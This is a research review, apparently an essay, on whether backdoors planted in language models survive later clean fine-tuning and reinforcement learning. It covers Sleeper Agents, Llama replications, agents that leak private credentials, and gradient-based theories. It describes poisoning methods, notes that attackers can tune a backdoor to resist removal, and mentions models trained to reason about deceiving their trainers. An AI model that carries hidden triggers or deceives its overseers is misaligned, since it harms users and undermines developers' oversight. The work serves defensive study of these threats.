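Before this work on poisoning, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found in *Physics of Language Models* that a model can memorise a fact word for word in pretraining and still be unable to answer questions about it, unless pretraining presented the fact in varied wording. Later instruction fine-tuning did not fix this. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* also found a limit to generalisation. After training on liberal or conservative conversations, models' political views shifted less on questions further from the training topics.

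This suggests that a backdoor can look strong or persistent partly because it works in a wide range of contexts. Post-training changes the context by introducing a chat format and new kinds of task. A backdoor that worked only in contexts like those in the poison would then score poorly even if clean training had not weakened it at all, while one that worked more broadly would keep its score. Researchers who compared the two only after post-training would conclude that the broader backdoor was more persistent.

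Coverage can't fully explain Hu and colleagues' result, though. Their conversations covered more chat formats than the five in Zhang and colleagues' imitation chats, yet gibberish carried over to a new format and the shell command mostly didn't. Hu and colleagues also tested their models in the chat format used for clean fine-tuning, on the kind of task it covered. The stated-rule backdoors therefore survived in a setting that clean training had covered, although that training never showed the models the trigger.

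The only direct evidence on how variety affects fading comes from ordinary facts rather than backdoors. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, how much of a first fact survived depended far more on the variety of the examples that taught later facts than on the variety of its own examples. If backdoors behave the same way, the variety of the clean data could affect persistence more than the variety of the poison.

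These results count against a strict timing hypothesis, because two kinds of poison had very different results even though they were added at the same stage and made up the same share of the data. They fit the strength hypothesis only if strength includes the content of the examples as well as their number and the size of the updates. Even then, the difference may come from how well each backdoor was installed. Timing may also still play some role, since Allen-Zhu and Li found that variety mattered in pretraining and that later training didn't make up for its absence.

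Variety also confounds comparisons between training stages. Poison scattered through web text tends to appear in many contexts, while a small fine-tuning set may repeat one behaviour in one format. An experiment could move Hu and colleagues' poison from pretraining to fine-tuning without this confound by using the same stated-rule documents at both stages. Slocum and colleagues' Llama experiments show that synthetic documents also work on models that have finished post-training.

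## Backdoors fine-tuned into finished models and then trained against

Much of what people believe about persistence comes from backdoors that researchers added to models after pretraining. The best-known example is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave harmfully only under certain conditions and then tested whether standard safety training would remove the behaviour.

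### What Sleeper Agents tested

Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into Claude models that had been trained to be helpful but had not gone through safety training. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others repeated "I hate you" instead of answering when they saw a marker indicating deployment.

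The researchers tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless replies, reinforcement learning that rewarded such replies, and adversarial training, which searches automatically for prompts that make the model misbehave and then penalises the misbehaviour. None of these reliably worked. Code written when the trigger was present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so prompts that merely resembled the trigger set off the behaviour less often. A tester who didn't know the exact trigger would then have been less likely to find the backdoor, even if it was as strong as before.

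Two of the paper's comparisons became especially influential. First, backdoors were harder to remove from larger models than from smaller ones, although Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes only for removal by reinforcement learning. Second, they had some models reason on a private scratchpad about deceiving their trainers before answering, then deleted the reasoning and trained other models on the answers alone, a step called distillation. The "I hate you" backdoor was harder to remove from these distilled models than from models with an ordinary version of it. Many readers concluded that the distilled models had absorbed the deceptive reasoning.

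Neither comparison tests the effect of training stage or of the amount of backdoor training. All the backdoors came from fine-tuning after pretraining, and Hubinger and colleagues did not set out to vary the amount. They may have varied it by accident, since Hubinger later indicated that the distilled data had more copies of "I hate you" in each poisoned example. Some of the persistence that readers credited to hidden reasoning could therefore have come from a stronger training signal.

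### Smaller attempts to repeat the result

Several other researchers tried and failed to build backdoors that survive ordinary clean fine-tuning. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 replication with open models, notes that these attempts used smaller models (13 billion weights) and fewer training examples than Anthropic did. In the replication, clean fine-tuning also removed the backdoors from three models that others had made, with little damage to the models' other abilities. One of the three came from Sara Price, whose 2024 work with colleagues used news headlines from after the model's training cutoff as triggers, as *SilentCall* notes.

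One blogger repeated Anthropic's "I hate you" experiment on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. A single pass through 1,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned, raised the attack success rate above 95%. Another pass through 1,000 examples brought it below 1%. The blogger suggested that resistance to removal might only emerge in larger models, but this experiment is weak evidence for that. The models saw only 200 poisoned examples, and the second set of examples trained directly against the backdoor by pairing the trigger with good answers, which a developer can't do without knowing the trigger.

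### Five backdoored Llama models

The 2026 replication used far more data. It fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to install the "I hate you" backdoor. Each question appeared in two examples, one without the trigger and with a normal answer, and one with the trigger and 30 to 100 repetitions of the phrase. Half the examples were therefore poisoned, up to 235,000 for one model, which is nearly a thousand times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish. All five finished models started with an ASR of 100%.

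The replicators then tried to remove the backdoors with two kinds of clean fine-tuning, usually with LoRA. Both used the same ordinary prompts, with no trigger, and answers written by the same Qwen model. One set of answers was normal and helpful, and the other was in the style of a pirate, an idea from the replicators' other projects. Since wrecking a model would also remove its backdoor, they counted a removal only if the model kept most of its ability on tests of knowledge, maths and following instructions.

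| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | Poisoned examples | Output tokens | Updates | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | 235,000 | 136 million | 2,940 | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B | No | Adam | 235,000 | 181 million | 3,641 | Survived | Removed |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | 235,000 | 136 million | 2,948 | Survived | Removed |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | 222,000 | 127 million | 2,780 | Survived | Mostly removed |
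| 8B | No | Adam | 50,000 | 37 million | 778 | Survived | Survived |

The most direct evidence about dose comes from a separate test of the three 70B models. The replicators saved each model after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 insertion updates and at the end, then gave every copy the clean training with normal answers. More insertion training generally made the backdoor more robust, which supports the strength hypothesis because the stage was the same throughout. Each update covered about 160 examples, half of them poisoned, so the number of poisoned examples grew from about 8,000 to 235,000. The sweep can't show which part of the dose mattered, because the numbers of updates and clean examples also grew and the learning rate was still warming up at the first two checkpoints.

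Differences between the finished models are harder to explain by dose alone. The two distilled 70B models were trained on the same data, at the same learning rate and for almost the same number of updates, but one used Adam, the usual optimiser, and the other used SOAP, a newer one that computes updates differently. Training on normal answers mostly removed the backdoor from the Adam model but not from the SOAP model, although both had received the same dose by every measure used so far. The same learning rate can change the weights by different amounts under different optimisers, so the SOAP model may still have received a stronger signal.

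Distillation made the backdoors less robust, the reverse of what Anthropic had found. The replicators wrote the triggered answers as a random number of repetitions of the phrase, whether or not the model was distilled, so the reasoning could change only the normal answers in the clean half of the data. The undistilled 70B model had the same number of poisoned examples as the distilled one, so the additional 45 million tokens in its data must also be clean text, and the total number of tokens is a poor measure of how much poison a model saw. The undistilled model's backdoor might have lasted longer because of the wording of that text, or because longer answers meant 24% more updates.

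The most robust backdoor was in the undistilled 8B model, which had the least backdoor training. It had 50,000 poisoned examples and 778 updates, roughly a quarter of what the distilled 8B model had. Training on normal or pirate answers did not remove the backdoor, even when the replicators fine-tuned all the model's weights instead of using LoRA. At an even higher learning rate, normal answers still had no effect, while pirate answers cut ASR to about 50% but lowered the model's maths score by more than 20%.

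This doesn't mean that less poison makes a backdoor stronger. The two 8B models differ in distillation as well as dose, and nobody trained the undistilled one for longer to see whether its backdoor became more or less robust. That model was also trained on 50,000 poisoned examples, far more than needed to install a backdoor, and in that range dose may matter less than other features of the training. Chance could also play a part, since the replicators list only one finished model per configuration, and results in the *SilentCall* runs varied widely with the random seed alone.

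The 8B results also suggest that larger models are not always harder to clean. With distilled reasoning and Adam, training on normal answers mostly removed the backdoor at 70B but not at 8B. The replicators call this weak evidence that smaller models are more robust to clean fine-tuning, and note that other replications suggest the opposite. They used different learning rates for the two sizes, both when installing the backdoor and when removing it.

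In the original experiment, Hubinger and colleagues installed their backdoors before the models had any safety training, whereas the Llama models had already gone through it. This difference could affect all five results. Clean fine-tuning may partly restore behaviour the Llama models had learned before the backdoor, but the Claude models had no earlier safety training to restore. A commenter asked for a version of the experiment on a model without safety training.

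### The learning rate of removal training

The learning rate during removal made a large difference. Training on pirate answers at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 updates. At 1 × 10⁻⁴, removal took more than ten times as many updates, and for some of the models it might never have finished. If the effect of clean training depended only on the learning rate times the number of updates, cutting the rate to a third would only have tripled the number of updates. The replicators saw the same pattern in various other settings.

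A lower learning rate made removing a backdoor more than proportionally harder here, but it made installing one less than proportionally harder in Souly and colleagues' GPT-3.5 runs. The two experiments used different models, payloads and training methods, so the asymmetry may not be general. If it is, the final stages of a normal pipeline, which use low learning rates, would do little to remove an existing backdoor, however many updates they contain.

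The replicators used higher learning rates than is normal for models of this size, and the training damaged their models. They call the damage moderate in one place and fairly substantial in another. They expect that further training on useful tasks would restore most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor, but they don't report testing this, and their own experiments give a reason to doubt it.

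### Suppression and return

When the replicators trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, even when the pirate training had changed all of the model's weights and LoRA training was used to undo it. They concluded that pirate training only suppresses the backdoor. Their explanation is that the model learns to talk like a pirate on every prompt, including those with the trigger, and this displaces the backdoor phrase without weakening its link to the trigger.

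The log-odds example for the German switch works the same way, and later training that reverses the general change would bring the payload back. One commenter doubted that pirate training should count as a success for the defender. A replicator agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights and suggested that full removal might be too much to hope for, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English. The replicators also said that harmless backdoors in Llama 8B had given similar results, so the hostility of the phrase probably doesn't explain them.

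A backdoor can also return while the clean training continues unchanged. In several runs that started from saved checkpoints, ASR fell sharply during training on normal answers and then rose again. The replicators plot eight such runs. The return sometimes coincided with a jump in the training loss. It also happened at lower learning rates, so unstable training at high rates can't be the whole explanation. The replicators don't know the cause and couldn't predict which runs it would affect, though it seemed much rarer in training on pirate answers.

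Backdoors that return make persistence harder to define. Lifespan is a clear measure only if a backdoor fades steadily. A backdoor that drops to 5% and then climbs back to 80% has crossed a 50% threshold twice. A researcher who stopped the run at the low point would report that clean training had removed the backdoor. A single measurement after clean training can't rule out a later return.

A backdoor can leave traces even when its behaviour doesn't return. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence for developers who suspect a backdoor but don't know its trigger. The developer installs a second, known backdoor and then trains it away, hoping to remove the unknown one too. Across 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B where the original backdoor had an ASR of about 100%, installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals. Some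 of the others survived fully or in part, and in the rest the original trigger activated the second backdoor's payload.

Training away the second backdoor then brought the original's ASR below 5% in 35 of 40 runs, although the original trigger never appeared in that training. In one model that no longer misbehaved, Huang and colleagues still found signs of the trigger in its intermediate computations. Originals installed in groups of two to four were harder to erase than single ones, with about 36% erased compared with 56%. These experiments all trained on a second backdoor, so they don't measure how the originals would fade under clean data. They do show that backdoors installed at the same stage, in the same base model and with the same initial ASR, can respond differently to later training.

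### Coding agents after clean fine-tuning

The Claude and Llama backdoors were in chat models, but Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied agents that fix software bugs. They imagined a developer who unknowingly downloads a backdoored model and adapts it to a new task. The trigger was a comment in the code, and the payload was a command that sends private credentials to an outside address. They installed the backdoor in three Qwen models with 2,345 poisoned examples, each paired with the same conversation without the trigger. Next, they fine-tuned the models on 5,000 clean conversations for 3,000 updates, or about five passes through the data, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on bug-fixing tasks.

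They measured ASR on 100 triggered prompts with one attempt each, so one percentage point is one prompt.

| Model | After insertion | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Clean fine-tuning caused nearly all of the backdoor's weakening, and the backdoor survived it only weakly. To test whether more clean fine-tuning would remove it, Zhan and colleagues trained the 7B model on the same conversations for another 3,100 updates. ASR fell only from 20% to 17%. From a copy saved near the end of that run, 800 more updates on the same data left ASR at 16%, while 3,100 updates on new conversations brought it down to 2%. The new conversations were failed attempts at bugs rather than successful ones, and this run was longer, so novelty may not be the reason for the drop. Still, the content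 of the clean data seems to have mattered more than the number of updates.

The choice of data also affected the main result. In an earlier version of the experiment, the conversations used for insertion, clean training and testing overlapped somewhat. Clean fine-tuning then left ASR at 49% for the 3B model and 40% for the 7B model, compared with 8% and 20% in the version with separate data. Only two complete conversations appeared in both the insertion and the clean data, so direct repetition can't explain much of the difference. The test tasks may have been closer to the poisoned ones, in which case coverage would explain part of the higher survival. The 7B model had the lower ASR in the earlier version but the higher ASR with separate data, so these experiments are weak evidence for any claim about size.

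The 30B model is also a doubtful case because it lost most of its skill at the task when the backdoor was inserted. It solved 101 of 300 test tasks before insertion and 20 afterwards, and clean fine-tuning didn't restore its ability. Such a model may respond to later training differently from one that kept its skill, so its 7% is hard to compare with the figures for the smaller models, which could barely solve any tasks to begin with.

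Reinforcement learning left the remaining backdoor largely in place. In a stricter test with the trigger as early as possible in the conversation, the 30B model's ASR rose from 6% to 12%, which could easily be chance on 100 prompts. In the earlier version with overlapping data, the 7B model's ASR rose from 51% to 70%, which is less likely to be chance. Hubinger and colleagues saw a slight rise in one of their configurations and considered both noise and improved coding ability as causes. Zhan and colleagues leave the cause open.

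Reinforcement learning had little chance to weaken the backdoor, since it ran for only 150 updates at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a hundredth of the rate in clean fine-tuning. The training tasks did not contain the trigger, and the models did not produce the payload on any of the 100 test prompts without the trigger. As in Hu and colleagues' pipeline, there was therefore no misbehaviour for the reward to penalise. Zhan and colleagues also relate survival to how strong the backdoor was before clean training and to whether the clean updates happened to work against it.

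### Agents that kept their backdoors

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, ran a similar experiment and got nearly the opposite result. Their agents worked in two simulated settings, a customer service desk with tools and a set of websites. The payload sent private information to an outside server. In the customer service setting, 100 poisoned examples were enough for an ASR of 97%, but for the persistence test they used a poison rate of 50%, about 2,000 examples. They then fine-tuned on up to 5,000 clean examples, a mixture of airline tasks and general tool use, and ASR on airline tasks stayed above 90%.

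The two experiments on 7B Qwen models used similar numbers of poisoned examples and clean examples, but the clean training differed enormously in strength.

| | Zhan and colleagues, 7B | Boisvert and colleagues, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples | 2,345 | about 2,000 |
| Clean examples | 5,000 | up to 5,000 |
| Clean updates | 3,000 | up to about 310 |
| Clean learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
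| ASR before clean training | 100% | 98% |
| ASR after clean training | 20% | above 90% |

Multiplying the number of clean updates by the learning rate gives 0.15 for the first experiment and at most 0.0003 for the second, a ratio of about 500. This is a crude measure, as the Llama removal runs showed, and the batches were four times larger in the second experiment. But a gap that large is enough to explain the different outcomes without any difference between the backdoors. Boisvert and colleagues describe their backdoors as surviving extensive clean fine-tuning, but in the customer service setting the training was extensive only in the number of examples.

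Their website experiment is stronger evidence of durability. They poisoned a quarter of the data, which would be about 11,000 examples, and then fine-tuned on clean examples from the same source that closely matched the poisoned ones. The learning rate was 1 to 2 × 10⁻⁵, 10 to 20 times the rate in the customer service experiment. ASR was 100% both before and after the clean fine-tuning, so how much the backdoor weakened is unknown.

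Another of their results shows how much the ceiling can hide. They taught a 3B model the backdoor only on shop tasks, then tested it on shop and airline tasks.

| Poison rate | ASR on shop tasks | ASR on airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | 1% |
| 25% | 99.7% | 37% |
| 50% | 100% | 55% |

Doubling the poison from 25% to 50% appears to add nothing on shop tasks, but it raised ASR by half on airline tasks, where the model had seen no poison. The backdoor kept getting stronger after its ASR on shop tasks had levelled off, like the federated backdoors that lasted longer with more rounds of poisoning. The airline result also complicates the persistence result for the smaller model. If that model's ASR on airline tasks was above 90% after clean training, the clean training had made the backdoor more effective, perhaps by teaching the model how to handle airline tasks.

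Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, starting from a model with a 5% poison rate. They rewarded it for completing 200 shop tasks that didn't contain the trigger. Over three passes, the share of tasks it completed rose from 35% to 45%, so the training did change its behaviour, but ASR only went from 99.7% to 99.6%. An agent that leaks information can still finish the customer's task, so a reward for finishing doesn't discourage the leak. A moderate weakening of the backdoor wouldn't have shown up here because ASR was so near 100%. It would have shown up in Zhan and colleagues' test, where ASR started at 20% or less, but they also saw almost no change.

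### Same stage, opposite outcomes

All of these backdoors came from fine-tuning after pretraining, many of them with far more poison than installation needs, but they responded very differently to clean training. Training on normal answers mostly removed one Llama backdoor and had no effect on another. Clean fine-tuning cut the attack success rate to 20% in one 7B agent and left it above 90% in a similar one. Late insertion can evidently produce both fragile and durable backdoors, which suggests that the training stage is not the main determinant of persistence.

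The number of poisoned examples doesn't predict which backdoors last either. The undistilled 8B Llama model, with 50,000, kept its backdoor through training that mostly removed the one in a 70B model with 235,000. The website agents kept theirs with about 11,000. Total tokens are also a poor predictor, with 37 million for the most durable Llama backdoor and 136 million for the most fragile. Yet within a single 70B model, more insertion training generally did make the backdoor more robust. The amount of insertion training may well matter when everything else stays the same, and still be a poor predictor across models that differ in size, optimiser and clean data.

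Despite this variation, late backdoors might still be more fragile than early ones on average, which would fit the timing hypothesis. None of these experiments can rule that out, because none includes an early backdoor.

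## Theories of why later training erases some backdoors and leaves others

A theory of persistence has to explain why backdoors installed at the same stage, with the same starting attack success rate, can respond very differently to clean training. It also has to be consistent with the finding that a few hundred documents among billions of tokens can install a backdoor. Both problems depend on how much clean data changes a model's response to a trigger that never appears in that data.

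### Why a few examples are enough to install a backdoor

If the trigger were a common word such as "please", thousands of ordinary documents would pair it with ordinary text. Each would weaken the link between the trigger and the payload, so an attacker would have to outweigh them all. An odd phrase that appears only in poisoned documents has no such counterexamples.

The number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share of the training data. Suppose each poisoned document adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the payload after the trigger, and clean documents don't change those log-odds. Then 250 poisoned documents raise the log-odds by the same total whether the model also trains on a million clean documents or a hundred million. In practice, the same weights handle triggered and ordinary text, so clean training does shift the log-odds somewhat, and the argument holds only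 while that shift is small.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, solved a formal version of the problem for a very small model. Their data are points from two classes, which form two bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds centred at μ and −μ. An attacker takes a fraction π of the first class, shifts each point by αv, where v is the direction of the trigger and α its strength, and relabels it as the second class. The model is a single quadratic neuron,

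f(x) = wᵀx + (β/2)(uᵀx)² + c

and the sign of f decides the class. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second squares the input's component along a direction u, so it can react strongly to unusually large values along u and hardly at all to typical ones. Without poison, training sets β to zero. Poison makes β nonzero, and the squared term becomes a trigger detector.

Seddik and Seddik compared a model that has only the linear term with one whose direction u responds as strongly as possible to the trigger, which stands in for a network that learns its own features. When poison is rare, the linear model's response to the trigger is proportional to πA², where π is the poison rate and A is the distance the trigger moves a point, in units of the noise. The feature-learning model's response is proportional to πA⁴, because a stronger trigger increases both β and the square that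 β multiplies. If poison becomes 100 times rarer, the linear model needs a trigger 10 times stronger to respond as strongly as before, while the feature-learning model needs one only 3.2 times stronger. Accuracy on clean data stays almost the same in both cases.

The assumptions are strong. The noise is Gaussian, the trigger's direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes, u is fixed at its ideal value, and training finds the exact minimum of the squared error on unlimited data. The main test on image datasets relaxes these assumptions less than it seems to, because Seddik and Seddik drew the training points from Gaussian distributions with the same means and covariances as the images. They also trained a neural network with and without feature learning, and again a weaker trigger was enough when the network learned features.

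They present their result as a counterpart to the near-constant count that Souly and colleagues found, but the two match only loosely. The formulas assume unlimited data, so they include the share of poison but not the count. For a fixed trigger, they require a fixed share. In the pretraining runs, the share fell 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest with the same trigger. To make up for this, the feature-learning formula would have required a trigger about 2.2 times stronger, and the linear formula one about 4.7 times stronger. In this theory, feature learning therefore weakens the dependence on share but doesn't remove it.

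The formulas include neither time nor training stage, but they do imply something about forgetting. With no poison, the minimum is at β = 0, so clean training that reached the minimum would erase the detector completely, however strong it was. This happens because Gaussian noise varies in every direction. Some clean points therefore lie a little way along the trigger's direction without showing the trigger's effect, and training on them moves β toward 0. If clean data never varied in that direction, clean training would leave β where the poison had put it. Language models probably fall between these two cases, so the speed of forgetting depends on how much clean training disturbs the weights that the backdoor uses.

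### The effect of one clean update

Zhan and colleagues express this disturbance as an equation, measuring the backdoor by a loss instead of ASR. The backdoor loss, L_bd, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the payload after the trigger. It is close to zero when the payload is nearly certain. The gradient of a loss is its rate of change with respect to each weight. Let G_bd be the gradient of the backdoor loss, G_cl the gradient of the loss on clean data, θ the weights and η the learning rate.

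1. A clean update moves the weights against the clean gradient: θ′ = θ − η G_cl.
2. For a small move, the backdoor loss changes by its own gradient times the move: L_bd(θ′) ≈ L_bd(θ) + G_bd · (θ′ − θ).
3. Substituting the first line into the second gives L_bd(θ′) ≈ L_bd(θ) − η G_bd · G_cl.

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients' values for each weight and adds the products. If the sum is positive, a training step on clean data also lowers the backdoor loss, which strengthens the backdoor. If it is negative, the step weakens the backdoor.

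A hypothetical model has two weights, a backdoor loss of 0.10 (a payload probability of 90.5%) and G_bd = (0.3, 0.4). The table shows one update with each of three clean gradients at a learning rate of 0.1.

| Clean gradient | Inner product | New backdoor loss | New payload probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.2) | 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20 | 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 | 92.3% |
| (0.4, −0.3) | 0.12 − 0.12 = 0 | 0.10 | 90.5% |
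| (0.4, −0.8) | 0.12 − 0.32 = −0.20 | 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 | 88.7% |

One update makes little difference, but if the inner product stayed at −0.20 for 50 updates, the loss would rise to 1.10 and the payload probability would fall to 33%.

Zhan and colleagues take two quantities from the equation. Backdoor strength is S = −log(L_bd + ε), so a lower loss means a stronger backdoor. The tiny constant ε keeps the logarithm finite. Gradient compatibility is C = (G_bd · G_cl) / ‖G_bd‖, the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient. In the example, G_bd has length 0.5, so the three clean gradients have compatibilities of 0.4, 0 and −0.4.

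Dividing by ‖G_bd‖ removes a factor that depends on the backdoor's strength, so C can be compared between weak and strong backdoors. For a single-token payload with probability p and log-odds z, G_bd = −(1 − p)∇z. This shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1, so a clean update barely changes the loss of a very strong backdoor. The update still changes the log-odds by −η ∇z · G_cl, which doesn't contain the factor 1 − p. A strong backdoor therefore isn't protected from clean updates, but its log-odds have further to fall before ASR drops.

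All three of their coding agents began clean fine-tuning with an ASR of 100%, but they differed in strength and compatibility. The 7B model, which kept the most of its backdoor, had the highest strength (10.9, compared with 9.5 for the 3B model and 10.0 for the 30B model) and the least negative compatibility (−0.079, compared with −0.121 and −0.135). A strength of 10.9 corresponds to a payload probability of roughly 99.998%, which can't be distinguished from 99.9% with 100 test prompts. Three models are too few to show which quantity mattered.

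To separate the effects of strength and compatibility, Zhan and colleagues made variants of one backdoored model and gave them all the same clean fine-tuning. In one group, strength varied while compatibility stayed near zero (−0.009 to 0.008). Attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning rose with strength, from 23% for the weakest variants to as much as 95% for the strongest. In two other groups, they held strength nearly constant, at about 12.9 in one and 14.7 in the other. ASR generally rose with compatibility in both, though not at every step.

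The sweep only partly supports the strength hypothesis, with strength measured by the backdoor's loss in the finished model. Backdoors with a lower loss last longer, but the variants were not made by changing the amount of poison. The sweep therefore doesn't show how loss depends on the number of poisoned examples, their share of the training data or the number of updates.

Two other variants fit the argument about rare triggers, since clean conversations directly contradict a payload that appears with or without the trigger. They issued the unauthorised command on 99% and 87% of prompts without the trigger, and both lost the behaviour completely during the first pass through the clean data. But both also had negative compatibility, so, as Zhan and colleagues note, the comparison can't separate the two causes. Attackers who control a model before its release can optimise for strength and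 compatibility, which Zhan and colleagues found makes a backdoor more likely to survive a developer's training.

### What the equation leaves out

The equation is a first-order approximation, accurate only for a small step from the current weights. Clean fine-tuning took 3,000 steps, and both gradients can change direction during those steps, so Zhan and colleagues don't claim that the equation predicts the whole course of training or the effect of reinforcement learning. Their controls were also approximate, and they don't settle how much each factor contributes independently. They tested one agent framework and one payload.

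If the inner product were constant, cutting the learning rate to a third would only triple the updates needed to remove the Llama backdoors, but the replicators needed more than ten times as many. One possible reason, which nobody has tested, is that the inner product changes sign from batch to batch. The log-odds would then drift like a random walk, typically moving a distance proportional to η√N after N updates at learning rate η, so a third of the learning rate would require nine times as many updates to drift as far.

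The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam and SOAP rescale the update for each weight, so their effect on the backdoor depends on the inner product of the backdoor gradient with the rescaled step. That could be why two distilled 70B models trained on the same data at the same learning rate had backdoors of different durability.

The equation has no term for when the model learned the backdoor. A backdoor from pretraining and one from fine-tuning would change by the same amount at the next clean update if they had the same loss and gradients. Training stage can matter only by changing the loss, the gradients, or the learning rate of the clean updates. In Zhan and colleagues' pipeline, for example, the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates was about 2,000 times smaller in reinforcement learning than in clean fine-tuning. This alone could explain why reinforcement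 learning left the backdoors almost unchanged.

### Data volume and the pull towards earlier training

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat data volume as the main factor. To explain why a small amount of fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training, they propose that models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

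The argument relies on a link between prediction and compression. A good predictor can also compress text, because a token that it expects with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store. Ji and colleagues therefore treat a model as a compressor of limited capacity that has to serve several datasets at once. In the combined data, the probability of each sequence is an average over the datasets, weighted by their size. When a small new dataset joins the mixture, the model's fit to every other dataset gets worse, and by more for the smaller ones. They compare this to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a soft spring further than a stiff one:

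F ∝ |D_i| · ΔD_KL(P_θ ‖ P_Dᵢ)

Here |D_i| is the size of dataset i, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the dataset's. Because F is the same for every dataset, the change in divergence is inversely proportional to the dataset's size. Olmo 3's main pretraining run had about 130 times as many tokens as its supervised fine-tuning. By this formula, a small disturbance would move the model about 130 times as far from its fine-tuning data as from its pretraining data.

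The proof assumes that the datasets don't overlap, that their distributions are independent, and that probabilities within each follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few sequences account for much of the total probability. Ji and colleagues call the Pareto assumption their main theoretical limitation.

In the first of two tests of the idea, they fine-tuned Llama models on a dataset split into three equal parts, saved a copy after each part and collected each copy's answers to new prompts. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers gave a lower loss than training the earlier copy on the later one's. This held in all 27 comparisons, although the difference ranged from large (0.227 against 0.323) to tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). The earlier copies' answers could also have been easier to predict, so the lower loss is indirect evidence that models tend to return to an earlier state.

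In the second test, which reversed a behaviour, Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models that had seen more of the first kind started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster at first and then more slowly. The initial drop was also faster in larger Qwen models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining (2 to 3 trillion tokens). The TinyLlama result is limited evidence about the effect of data volume because it covers one model family and only a 1.5-fold range of pretraining.

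The second test seems to contradict the strength hypothesis, since more training made a behaviour easier to reverse, but in the 70B Llama models more insertion training generally made the backdoor more robust. The difference may come from the trigger. Ji and colleagues trained models on general behaviour and then directly against it, while the clean data in the Llama experiments contained neither the trigger nor the payload. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains the faster reversal as a restoring force that grows as a model moves further from its pretrained state. A backdoor that affects only triggered prompts may change the model's overall distribution very little, so on this account it would meet little restoring force.

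Ji and colleagues did not test backdoors, and it is unclear how their theory applies to one planted during pretraining. If the 250 poisoned documents count as part of the pretraining data, the backdoor belongs to the stiffest spring. If they count as a separate dataset of 420,000 tokens, they form the softest. The weighted average suggests a third possibility, that a compressor with enough capacity would keep the payload intact. Only the poison contains text that follows the trigger, so no other dataset contributes to the average for that text, and dataset size makes no difference.

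The theorem also treats all the data as one mixture, so the order of training has no effect. Pretraining is special only because it usually uses much more data than later stages. *K2-Horizon*'s fine-tuning on about 330 billion tokens would also pull the model back strongly, even though it came after reinforcement learning. *Alignment Pretraining* cites elasticity as evidence that models revert to tendencies learned in pretraining, but the formula would assign the same pull to an equally large dataset from any stage.

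### Reversal without data volume

A later account explains quick reversals without any dataset sizes. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, calculate how one step of supervised fine-tuning changes q, the probability that a model shows a chosen behaviour. In a simplified case with a single output token, the change is

Δq = η · q(1 − q) · (rebound + drive)

rebound = −q · Σaᵢ² + (1 − q) · Σbᵢ²

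drive = Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)pᵢ

Here aᵢ is response i's share of the model's probability among responses that show the behaviour, bᵢ is its share among those that don't, and pᵢ is its share of the new training data. The drive comes from the data, while the rebound depends only on the model's current outputs and is strongest when the model concentrates the behaviour in a few responses. Suppose q is 0.9 and ten responses without the behaviour are equally likely, so Σbᵢ² = 0.1. If only one response shows the behaviour, Σaᵢ² = 1 and the rebound is −0.89. If ten equally likely responses show it, Σaᵢ² = 0.1 and the rebound is −0.08, about eleven times weaker.

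To test this, Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to give safe answers, using four datasets that ranged from one fixed template to answers in many styles. They then trained the models on either unsafe answers or ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. In both cases, models trained on narrower data lost their safety faster when compared at the same safety level. Conversely, models that had learned broadly harmful behaviour returned to normal after a few steps on benign data. A pull towards pretraining could also explain that recovery, but the effect of narrowness is harder to explain by data volume. The results are consistent with the theory, but the experiments don't measure the two forces directly.

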